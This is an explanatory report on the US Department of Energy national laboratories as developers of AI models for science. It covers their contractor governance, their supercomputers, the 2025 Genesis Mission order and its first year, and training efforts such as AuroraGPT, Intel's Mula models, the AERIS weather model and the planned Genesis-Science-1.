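# United States Department of Energy National Laboratories as Developers of Frontier AI Models

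## What are the DOE national laboratories, and who runs them?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. Many have thousands of staff, and they work on physics, energy, materials and computing. Three also design nuclear weapons. The government runs one laboratory itself and pays a university, a company or a consortium to run each of the others, where the scientists work for that contractor. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the laboratories the additional job of building AI models for science. The programme is called the Genesis Mission. DOE describes it in *The Genesis Mission* (2025) as a way to join laboratories, companies and universities in using AI for energy, basic science and national security.

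### From the bomb project to 17 laboratories

The system began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge for that work, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017). The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, then built a standing network of national laboratories to supplement universities and industry, according to *The National Laboratory System* by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the 17 laboratories. DOE was created in 1977, after most of its laboratories. *From the Manhattan Project to Fusion*, in Power Magazine, traces the department to both the bomb project and energy programmes that several other agencies had run until then.

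DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. These ten, which include Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, do mostly unclassified research, publish it, and open their large instruments to outsiders. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and much of their work is secret. The Alliance to Save Energy's *Department of Energy National Labs* notes that Livermore's contractor has its contract with NNSA. Other DOE offices oversee the remaining four laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* lists Idaho, which works on nuclear energy under the contractor Battelle Energy Alliance, and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one of the 17 that the government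 staffs and runs itself.

### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

Contractors have run the laboratories from the beginning, a practice that slides from Jefferson Lab, another Office of Science site, date to the Manhattan Project. The main reason has hardly changed since. The Congressional Research Service explains that officials believed federal rules made it hard to recruit and keep scientists, and that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors.

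At Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, for example, the federal government owns the site. UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company wholly owned by the University of Chicago, holds the contract to run the laboratory, according to the Department of Energy (2006). The University of Chicago reports in *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC* that its president chairs the company's board and that about 3,800 people work at the laboratory. They are employees of the contractor, not civil servants. The DOE Office of Science, in *Contract Management*, puts the laboratory's annual operating budget at more than $1 billion.

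DOE sets the tasks. Its contract for Berkeley, which follows the same model as Argonne's, requires the contractor to "accomplish the missions and programs assigned by" the Department of Energy. At the start of each year the department writes down goals, objectives and a few specific outcomes it wants, and attaches them to the contract.

*Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), a standard contract clause, governs the approval of dangerous work. It requires the contractor to define the job, analyse the hazards, put controls in place, work within those controls, and use what it learns to improve them. DOE and the contractor must agree on the conditions for starting work, and those conditions bind the contractor. The contractor documents this procedure in a Safety Management System, which a federal contracting officer reviews and approves. DOE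 therefore ordinarily approves the system, and the contractor's own managers apply it to each job. More hazardous work requires higher-level approval, and nuclear facilities have their own stricter rules. If the contractor causes serious harm or an imminent danger, or leaves a breach unresolved, the contracting officer can stop the work, and the contractor gets no extra time or fee for the delay.

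The Argonne Site Office, a federal office, oversees all this day to day. Its staff do some checks on their own and some of the oversight jointly with the contractor. They also tie their oversight closely to the contractor's internal assurance system, so the arrangement requires a good deal of trust in the contractor.

After each fiscal year, the Office of Science grades the contractor on eight goals, using a method the Department of Energy has used since fiscal 2006. The organisations that fund the research score the three goals on science and projects, and their scores are weighted by how much they spend. The site office scores safety, business systems, buildings and security. The leaders of the Office of Science decide the grade for the contractor's leadership of the laboratory. A B+ means that the contractor met expectations.

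The DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gave Argonne's contractor an A for research and a B+ for both safety and leadership, its two lowest marks. The contractor earned $6 million, 94% of the available fee, according to WTTW News's *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026). DOE gave a passing grade for safety even though, in the same review, it recorded several serious incidents with reactive chemicals, a shipment of radioactive waste whose contents Argonne had under-reported, and a contamination event at an accelerator building. A spokesperson told WTTW that the contamination event had left minor traces on the protective clothing and equipment of nine people.

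The fee is small next to a budget of more than $1 billion, and the 6% of it that the contractor missed comes to roughly $400,000. Keeping the contract matters more. DOE can extend it for good grades or invite rival bids when the term ends. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory also near Chicago, got a failing overall grade for fiscal 2021 and lost more than $1 million in fee for 2024, according to WTTW News' *Report Card Slams Budget Mismanagement, Safety Concerns at Fermilab* (2025). A new contractor then took over, and Fermilab's overall grade for fiscal 2025 was a B+.

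Argonne's operator has faced a much weaker threat of replacement. The University of Chicago had run the laboratory for 60 years before DOE first opened the contract to competition in 2006, and the university's company was the only bidder, according to *UChicago Inks $2.5B Deal to Retain Argonne Control* (2006). Extensions carried that five-year contract to September 2026, and in July 2026 DOE renewed it for another five years.

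### The supercomputers, and who gets time on them

In November 2025 the three fastest computers in the world, by the ranking in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), all stood at DOE laboratories. A Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The order at the top had not changed by November 2026, when Tom's Hardware, in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, gave these figures for the American machines:

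| Machine | Laboratory | Part of DOE | Speed (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | NNSA | 1.809 | 29.69 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 1.353 | 24.61 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Office of Science | 1.012 | 38.70 |

One exaflop/s is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second. The ranking counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which have the high precision that physics simulations tend to need.

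The laboratories have such machines mainly for simulation. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and since then the weapons laboratories have relied on computer models to judge whether the stockpile still works. The science laboratories have problems of similar size, such as modeling fusion plasmas or the Earth's climate. DOE builds supercomputers that no university could afford and lets outsiders use them, much as it does with particle accelerators. AI became a design goal later. Aurora has 63,744 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models, and its builders meant it for simulation, data science and machine learning, as Allen, Anchell and colleagues explain in *Aurora* (2025).

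A high place on the TOP500 does not necessarily mean a high place in AI, because owners enter the ranking by submitting a benchmark result and AI companies mostly don't submit one. The TOP500's organisers said that five large US companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, as quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

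Scientists compete for time on the open machines, mainly through a programme called INCITE. It allocates up to 60% of the time on Aurora and Frontier, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). Researchers from any country may apply, including those at companies. International panels review the proposals by discipline over four months, while the computing centres check whether each team's software is ready for the machine. Likely scientific impact is the most important criterion, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. For 2026, the programme received 143 proposals and made 75 awards (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2026). A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, allocates another 10% to 30% of the time on each machine, as insideHPC reported in *ASCR Leadership Computing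 Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Neither programme allocates time on El Capitan, which serves the weapons programme.

These awards are measured in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour, and each node on Aurora has six GPUs and two CPUs. Venkatasubramanian Vishwananath of the University of Michigan won a million node-hours on Aurora for 2026 to build AI models of materials. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, so the award equals about four days' use of the whole machine.

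DOE can also set aside computing time without such a contest. Oak Ridge's newest supercomputer, Lux, came from a partnership with the chipmaker AMD. About half of its time will go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD, as The Vanguard USA reported in *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

### What it takes to train a large model

A large language model is, in effect, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Their trained values are called weights. Training starts from random values. The developer feeds in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model writes fluently and has absorbed much of what was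 in the data.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that can continue any text but is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage shapes the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, and improves particular skills such as programming.

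The total number of arithmetic operations in training is the training compute, in FLOP. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb for pretraining is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A computer that kept up 10^18 operations a second would take about 70 days over it. One can't simply read such times off the TOP500, though, because AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers or shorter ones, on which GPUs run much faster, and because no real training run keeps every chip busy.

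A model's finished weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

A foundation model is one that its developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The data need not be ordinary text: Vishwananath's project is to build foundation models for materials. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. By that definition a materials model could beat every chatbot at predicting the properties of an alloy and still not be a frontier model. (The Frontier computer at Oak Ridge has nothing to do with the term.)

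The companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, differ from a laboratory in nearly all these respects. Private investors or shareholders own them. Their income comes from subscriptions, from businesses that pay to build on their models and, at Google, from advertising. They serve the general public, firms and governments, while a laboratory works mainly for DOE. A company with a better model than its rivals can gain a great deal of revenue, whereas Argonne's contractor would have earned about $6.4 million in fiscal 2025 with perfect grades.

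The laboratories also differ from companies in who can approve a large training run. A company's management can give its whole cluster to one model for three months. Doing the same on the Aurora supercomputer would take about 23 million node-hours, and the largest Aurora award among the 2026 highlights listed by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility was 1.3 million. A laboratory team would need DOE to set the machine aside for such a run.

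## What has the government asked the laboratories to build?

DOE's own scientists asked for much of this years before the Genesis Mission. In 2019 Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley held a series of "AI for Science" town halls, where about a thousand researchers discussed what machine learning could do for their fields, and the laboratories published a report the next year. A second report, in 2023, followed another round of workshops and extended the argument to energy and national security. It proposed foundation models that would learn from scientific data and papers, fast AI substitutes for slow simulations, and AI-controlled robotic laboratories.

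Later in 2023 Argonne helped launch the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which laboratories, universities and companies from several countries agreed to work together on very large models for science. A model with a trillion parameters would have been among the largest in the world at the time. But the consortium was voluntary, and members did not have to train such a model.

Most of these ideas are also in Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, however, makes one official responsible for them and sets dates.

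### The platform

Most of the practical instructions in the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) concern the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that is to join DOE's computers, data, AI models and experimental equipment. The order lists what the Energy Secretary must provide, as far as is practicable and lawful, but doesn't specify a design.

The platform needs supercomputers and secure cloud services that can train large models, run them after training (inference), and run simulations. Researchers also need secure access to federal collections, public datasets, companies' proprietary data, and synthetic data that DOE's computers generate. IFP, a think tank in Washington, uses the Protein Data Bank as an example of how valuable old data can be. Brookhaven, a DOE laboratory, began the collection of protein structures that became the data bank.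 Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize.

The order also calls for "domain-specific foundation models" across the sciences that the Mission covers. Work on some had already started by March 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), including a model for fusion plasmas confined by magnetic fields and another for images made with light and neutrons. The platform should also include smaller tools, such as surrogate models. A surrogate model learns from many runs of a slow physics simulation and then estimates the result of a new run in a fraction of the time, so an engineer can use it to screen thousands of designs and run the full simulation only on the best few.

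The order calls for AI agents that search through possible designs, judge experimental results and automate sequences of research tasks. An AI agent is a model with software around it that lets it act, for example by running a program, reading the output and choosing the next step.

The last item on the list is equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI would partly or wholly direct. To find a battery material that conducts ions faster, for example, a model could propose a few dozen recipes. Robots would mix and heat the samples, instruments would measure them, and software would return the measurements to the model, which would propose the next batch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) refers to this kind of cycle when it calls the platform a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". The order sets a deadline for reviewing which federal facilities could do such work, but it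 does not require a new robotic laboratory by any date.

### Who is responsible, and by when

Energy Secretary Chris Wright must carry out the Mission at DOE, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership", Tech Policy Press reported. Wright sets priorities within the department and must combine DOE's resources for the Mission in one secure platform. He may delegate daily management to a senior political appointee. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, is the Mission's director. Kratsios coordinates and issues guidance to the other federal agencies. The order gives him no direct control of the laboratories, so they still receive their instructions from DOE through the operating contracts.

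The deadlines run from the day of signature. The dates below follow from counting the days:

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 23 January 2026 | Wright submits a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 30 days after that | 22 February 2026 at the latest, if Wright was on time | Kratsios reviews the list and coordinates a longer one with other agencies |
| Day 90 | 22 February 2026 | Wright identifies the computing, storage and networks that the Mission can use |
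| Day 120 | 24 March 2026 | Wright identifies the first data and models and plans how to bring in more data |
| Day 240 | 22 July 2026 | Wright reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| Day 270 | 21 August 2026 | Wright seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |

DOE can meet each of the deadlines through day 240 with a document. The day 270 deadline is the first that calls for a working system, and the Secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" it, if Congress has provided the money. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so missing a deadline would embarrass the department but would not allow an outside group to sue.

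### Would a general-purpose model count?

None of the order's deadlines is for a newly trained model. The order doesn't specify a model's size, the amount of training compute or a test that a model must pass. DOE could fulfil it with a few dozen specialised models for plasmas, alloys and power grids, without building a conversational model.

Broader phrases in the text include an opening reference to a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, a request for computers that can support large-scale training, and a hope for faster AI development as well as faster use of AI. An Energy Secretary who wanted to train a large general model could cite all of these, and no clause forbids it. But the text contains no instruction to train one, and DOE has so far turned to companies for general-purpose models. Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Broadband Breakfast's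 *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). A company will train even the Mission's own open-weight science model, Genesis-Science-1, with the laboratories supplying material and tests, as Arcee AI (2026) announced.

Gil described the purpose in much the same way in a February 2026 interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. He complained that discussion of the Mission was "overly centric on the AI" and said the point was AI "for science, for engineering". DOE was asking physicists to take AI seriously as a tool in their own field, not to make it their main work.

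The order likens the Mission to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition", and members of the administration also compared its scale to that of the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025). The comparison is loose, because each of those projects had a single goal, the bomb or the Moon landing, and success would be obvious, while the Mission has a platform to build and a long list of research problems to work on.

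### What officials have promised

Officials have claimed much more for the order than it requires. On the day of the signing, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) announced a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order contains no such target and refers only to accelerating discovery and raising the return on research spending. In February 2026, Gil went further and described a future in which AI speeds up research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast.

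A hundredfold gain is plausible for some steps, since a good surrogate model can replace a simulation that takes days, but it is much less plausible for a whole project. If computation takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because somebody still has to grow the crystals or wait for beam time at an accelerator. Robotic laboratories could shorten the other half, but few scientific instruments are automated yet.

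DOE's more specific targets are easier to check. The March slides set a goal of making some electricity grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by up to 10%. The doubling goal has no comparable measure. A year on, the milestones at the top of the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) are counts of projects, institutions and agencies, plus a new supercomputer and the value of partners' contributions. These describe how much activity the Mission has started but can't show whether scientists are discovering more.

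The Department of Energy has also changed its vocabulary. On 18 September 2026 its website still described the Mission as a way to "harness AI", but the same sentence now reads "harness Super Intelligence (SI)". The department made the change by 8 October, the date of *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), which already uses SI in place of AI.

DOE doesn't use "superintelligence" as AI researchers usually do, to mean a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The "SI models" in the October announcement include ones that a university team will train on the structures of RNA molecules, and several of the projects still have "AI" in their titles. The department's November fact sheet even describes the 2025 order as a plan to harness Super Intelligence, a term that appears nowhere in the order. The new name is therefore no evidence that the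 laboratories' systems have become more capable.

### Challenges and projects after one year

DOE announced 26 challenges in February 2026, six more than the minimum. They include designing materials with specified properties, finding new quantum algorithms, and digitising eight decades of nuclear research to make it searchable. An expanded list, with additions from other agencies, came out on 22 July, about five months later than the order's timetable implied. It had 33 entries, some of them new and some parts of existing ones, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One addition is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components, and another is to search decades of space data.

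Twenty agencies had joined by then, among them the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Science Foundation. DOE repeated that number in November. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, published that month, puts the number at around 15. The two counts may use different definitions of participation.

The main result of the first year is a portfolio of 297 research projects at 369 institutions. DOE chose 278 of them in July and announced 18 more in October, so one project must have been added some other way. Laboratories lead fewer than a third of the July projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by non-profit organisations. NNSA handles the security-focused challenges through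 a separate process, so these counts probably leave out some of the weapons laboratories' work for the Mission.

Most of the July projects are small first-phase studies. A first-phase team picks one research procedure, adds AI to it and measures whether the AI version is on course to be dramatically better. After six months, or nine if the team asks for more time, DOE decides whether the team may compete for a larger three-year award. For teams chosen in late July 2026, the earliest decision would come in late January 2027. DOE therefore did not yet have this evidence for most of its portfolio at the first anniversary.

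The larger projects are also still plans. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, in which 32 partners will apply AI to nuclear plants from design and licensing through operation. Brookhaven leads GridFM 2.0, which is meant to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours. If it succeeds, grid planners could test far more combinations of failed lines, weather and demand than they can today. Its value would depend on how closely its fast estimates match full simulations, especially in the rare cases that cause blackouts.

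### ModCon and the American Science Cloud

Two groups of laboratory teams build most of what these projects will share. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) works on models and data, and the American Science Cloud connects the computers and storage. NNSA funds additional teams of its own, and the platform's design covers both open and classified systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

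In Berkeley Lab's *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with the Genesis Mission’s ModCon*, Stefan Wild, a mathematician who leads one of ModCon's four core teams, describes what each team does. His team develops AI methods that many projects can reuse. Another works out how to fit AI into scientific procedures and shares what works. A third finds datasets and sets standards for them, partly with "data detectives" who track down what the laboratories already hold. The fourth handles intellectual property and agreements with outside partners.

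Wild's team is also building the Genesis Mission Proving Ground, a collection of tests for models and agents. The tests will cover robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change) and several kinds of scientific validity. This could be one of the more useful things the laboratories build, because a general chatbot can write a convincing paragraph about an alloy that could never exist. A materials scientist with the right data can catch that error where an ordinary benchmark would not.

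Berkeley Lab says ModCon will also "build and deploy self-improving AI models". DOE's slides show teams for AI self-improvement, for model evaluation, and for safety and security. Berkeley Lab doesn't specify what "self-improving" means. It could mean retraining a model on each day's measurements, or letting an agent rewrite the code that trains its successor, which would need much closer supervision.

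The American Science Cloud is the layer between a researcher and all the different machines. At present a scientist who wants to combine data from an X-ray source at one laboratory with a supercomputer at another may need two accounts, two security approvals and a way to move very large files. The Cloud is to offer a catalogue of data and models, tools to adapt a model to a new task, and a common way to request computing time. Its initial list has 17 infrastructure partners, from the Oak Ridge and Argonne computing centres to a digital twin of a fusion machine at the company General Atomics. (A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep in step with a real machine, so that they can try out changes on the copy.)

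A third body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, has a confusingly similar name. Its members, which include companies and universities, use it to look for partners and form working groups. It had around 70 members by November 2026, up from about 40 in July.

### Did DOE meet the day-270 deadline?

DOE showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, day 240, a month before the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the demonstration followed several delays and false starts, and some of the audience were disappointed that it was a pre-recorded video. Jens Dilling, the director of Jefferson Lab, called it very impressive. He had not seen the platform before, although some of his staff had built parts of it.

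The video showed a working environment where researchers from laboratories, universities and companies log in once with their existing institutional accounts. They use a "Model Access Gateway" to choose an AI model and generate a key (a code that lets their software use the model), then start work without a separate purchase. They can connect the model to simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools written by DOE, or add their own tools. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge said the single login had been both an administrative and a technical challenge.

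DOE met the deadline on a lenient reading of the order, which only required the Secretary to seek to demonstrate a first capability. He did so early. A stricter reading would require the platform to do something for at least one of the national challenges, as the order specifies. FedScoop describes a complex scientific workflow in the video but doesn't connect it to any of them, and a recording can't show how the system behaves with hundreds of users. Johney Green, the director of Savannah River National Laboratory, spoke that day of using the platform "as it emerges". The platform will get a better test when the project teams receive the access DOE has promised them.

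The gateway gives scientists frontier models that companies have trained. The laboratories contribute the tools, data and specialised models around them.

Much of the data is not ready for training. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets, but Gil told FedScoop in November 2026 that a "huge amount of effort" was still necessary. He pointed out that a dataset anyone can download may still be useless for training. The files from an old experiment might lack units or a record of how the detector was calibrated, and the person who knew may have retired. ModCon is developing AI agents that check datasets for such gaps and convert raw files into a form a model can learn from. Many scientific instruments also need upgrades before they can supply data in this way, and Gil said that work was not finished either.

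## Which models have the laboratories trained?

The laboratories have trained small language models from scratch and at least one specialised model that competes with the best in its field. They have had much less success with large language models. The best-documented attempt is AuroraGPT at Argonne, whose largest finished model as of August 2026 had 7 billion parameters. The Genesis Mission has since chosen a start-up, Arcee AI, to train its first large open model.

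### What Argonne planned

Argonne began AuroraGPT in March 2024 as an internal project, twenty months before the Genesis Mission. It planned for each model in the series to have more parameters or more training data than the one before, according to its *Project Overview*. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page *AuroraGPT* gives a planned range of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. The page doesn't mention a trillion-parameter model, although Argonne had helped launch the Trillion Parameter Consortium a few months before the project began.

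The models were to be trained on about 2 trillion tokens of general text, mostly from the web, and roughly 100 million scientific papers, according to *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025). The papers are mostly PDFs, and software that reads PDFs often garbles formulas and tables. Argonne wrote a program that estimates how difficult each file is to read and uses the slow, accurate parsers only on the difficult ones. Another program removes duplicates, because a model that sees the same paper many times tends to memorise it.

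Databases of molecules and proteins were harder to use because their records aren't prose. Putting every record into the same template produces millions of nearly identical sentences, which the model memorises too. The team therefore had a language model write a short account of each record and told it to keep to the facts and use every field.

After pretraining, Argonne planned to train the models on sample conversations and then on people's preferences. One of its methods, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer. The planned safety tests included WMDP, a public set of questions about knowledge useful for building biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Thakur reported no AuroraGPT scores on WMDP.

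### What Argonne has finished

By 2025 Argonne had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. In September of that year, its staff could choose from about 30 models on the laboratory's own servers. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the others came from companies. One of these was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which was as large as the largest model named in AuroraGPT's plan.

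The later models are mostly smaller or unfinished. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne, gave this status in August 2026:

| Parameters | Nodes | Tokens so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion (older software) | 256 | 7.77 trillion | Complete |
| 2 billion (newer software) | 256 | 4.67 trillion | Complete |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion, 13% of the target | Running |
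| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion, 3% of the target | Running |
| 80 billion | 512 | Almost none | Failed at step 14 |

The 2-billion-parameter model with the most training used public datasets in all three training stages. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) lists two general collections from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, followed by mathematics and code from Nvidia. Argonne's own collection of papers isn't on the list. The run shows that the team can keep a model training for 154,000 steps, but it doesn't test the project's main idea, that training on a large amount of scientific literature makes a model a better assistant for scientists.

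### Why the larger runs were hard

Some of the problems were ones that any new training team meets. In one version of the 2-billion-parameter run, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) fell in a normal-looking curve, but the model did no better than guessing on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for more than 17,000 steps.

Rounding caused the fault. The team stored the weights in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers close to 1 are about 0.008 apart. Some weights started at exactly 1, and their updates of about 0.00002 per training step were rounded away, so those weights never changed. The team fixed this by keeping the main copy of the weights in 32 bits. A 20-billion-parameter run then went from 27% to 44% on ARC-Easy within 800 steps, whereas an earlier run with the fault had stayed flat for 2,500 steps. Foreman and colleagues concluded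 that a team should test a model regularly during training, because the loss curve can look healthy despite such a fault.

Hardware failures also delay training. All 512 nodes in a training job work in step, so one failure stops them all. Such failures ended at least five of Argonne's runs within two weeks. The team now requests 522 nodes, trains on 512 and uses software to replace any that fail with spares. When a run froze without an error message in May 2026, the software waited half an hour, stopped the run, replaced a node and restarted training without human intervention. Foreman notes that Meta had the same problem, with 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and recovered from 99% of them automatically.

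The laboratory's scheduling rules also complicate training. INCITE, the programme that awards time on Aurora, favours jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine, or about 2,000 nodes. The simplest way to use more nodes is to enlarge the batch, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights. Up to a point, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. Beyond that point, extra nodes bring little gain and training becomes unstable. Simulations can usually make good use of the whole machine, but enlarging the batch to fill it can produce a worse language model. Argonne's team has kept most of its runs to 256 or 512 nodes.

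The team tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model with three different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), but with each one the calculations broke down within 14 steps. Foreman blames the 16-bit arithmetic at that model's width rather than a badly chosen setting, and recommends a slower start and a cap on the size of each update. These changes may well work, but in August 2026, more than two years after the project began, Argonne still had no language model of that size in training.

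### The Mula models

Intel, which made Aurora's GPUs, has trained larger language models on the machine than Argonne has, although only briefly. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes five models named Mula. All four authors work for Intel, so the models are Intel's, although they were trained on Argonne's computer.

Four of the five use a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in each layer with many smaller blocks, the experts, and adds a router. The router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores do any work. For a token with internal representation $x$, the output is

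$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $p_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it, and $k$ is the number of experts chosen. The model can store a great deal in its total parameters while each token pays only for the active ones. In the rule of thumb for training compute, $C \approx 6ND$, $N$ then stands for the active parameters. Companies now commonly build their largest models this way to save money, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

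To test the design, Intel's team trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion are active, on the same 4 trillion tokens. Each run used 256 nodes, about 2% of Aurora, with 3,072 GPU tiles (two per GPU). Across nine benchmarks, the dense model averaged 60.3% and the mixture of experts 67.0%. The mixture of experts reached the dense model's final average after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, the dense model scored 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and the mixture of experts scored 47.3%.

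The Allen Institute had already trained a model of almost the same design on the same dataset, and that model averaged 68.5%. The smaller Mula models are therefore mainly evidence that Intel's software trains models correctly on Aurora. They were not trained on any special scientific data.

The three larger models have 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but Vooturi and colleagues stopped training each one after 100 billion tokens, 2.5% of the dataset. They wanted to show that models of this size could be trained on the machine at all. The 220-billion-parameter model succeeded as an engineering test, but it would make a poor assistant after so little training.

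They also measured how well the 220-billion-parameter run used additional hardware. Scaling efficiency stayed at around 90% from 384 tiles to 12,288, about a tenth of Aurora, so 32 times as many tiles processed text roughly 29 times as fast. That is a good result, and it removes one possible explanation for the lack of a large model from Aurora. However, it measures only processing speed. The batch grew with the number of tiles, and at some point that growth reaches the limit Argonne's team describes.

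### AERIS, a model for weather

Argonne has done much better with AERIS, a model that only predicts the weather. A conventional forecast solves equations for the movement of air and heat over the whole globe, which takes hours on a large computer. AERIS instead learns from past weather, and models of this type produce a forecast in seconds. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather on a grid with points about 30 kilometres apart.

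AERIS (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) is a diffusion model that forecasts the weather. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the present state of the atmosphere, until it has an estimate of how the weather will change over the next 6 or 24 hours. Different starting noise leads to a different plausible forecast, so forecasters can run the model many times and judge how uncertain the outlook is from how far the results spread. To look further ahead, they feed each forecast back in as the new state of the atmosphere.

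In the team's own tests, AERIS beat IFS ENS, the leading European ensemble forecast, over the medium range of roughly one to two weeks, and was competitive with GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model for weather. AERIS also stayed stable for 90 days, while GenCast becomes unstable after about two weeks at the same resolution. A stable model keeps producing realistic weather, but its forecast for a given day three months ahead may still be wrong.

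The team trained versions of AERIS with 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters and ran the software on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. It could use nearly the whole machine because a weather map is easy to divide. Each group of GPUs processes certain windows of the map, so the team can add nodes without enlarging the batch. Seven of the authors have also worked on AuroraGPT, which suggests that AuroraGPT's slow progress is due more to the task than to the people. ORBIT, an earlier weather model from Oak Ridge, reached 113 billion parameters.

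Weather forecasting also suits a laboratory because the data are open, anyone can check a forecast against what happened, and the model doesn't have to be taught to converse or to refuse dangerous requests. But AERIS isn't a general-purpose model, so its success is weak evidence about whether Argonne could build a frontier model.

### Genesis-Science-1

In July 2026, DOE and Arcee AI announced plans for Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), an open-weight language model for scientific work. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes the model as "trillion-parameter-class" and says it will build on the next generation of the company's Trinity models.

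Arcee is a small company for such a job. Its largest earlier model, Trinity Large, is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. The largest model named in AuroraGPT's plan has the same total. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the company trained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs for roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital it had raised.

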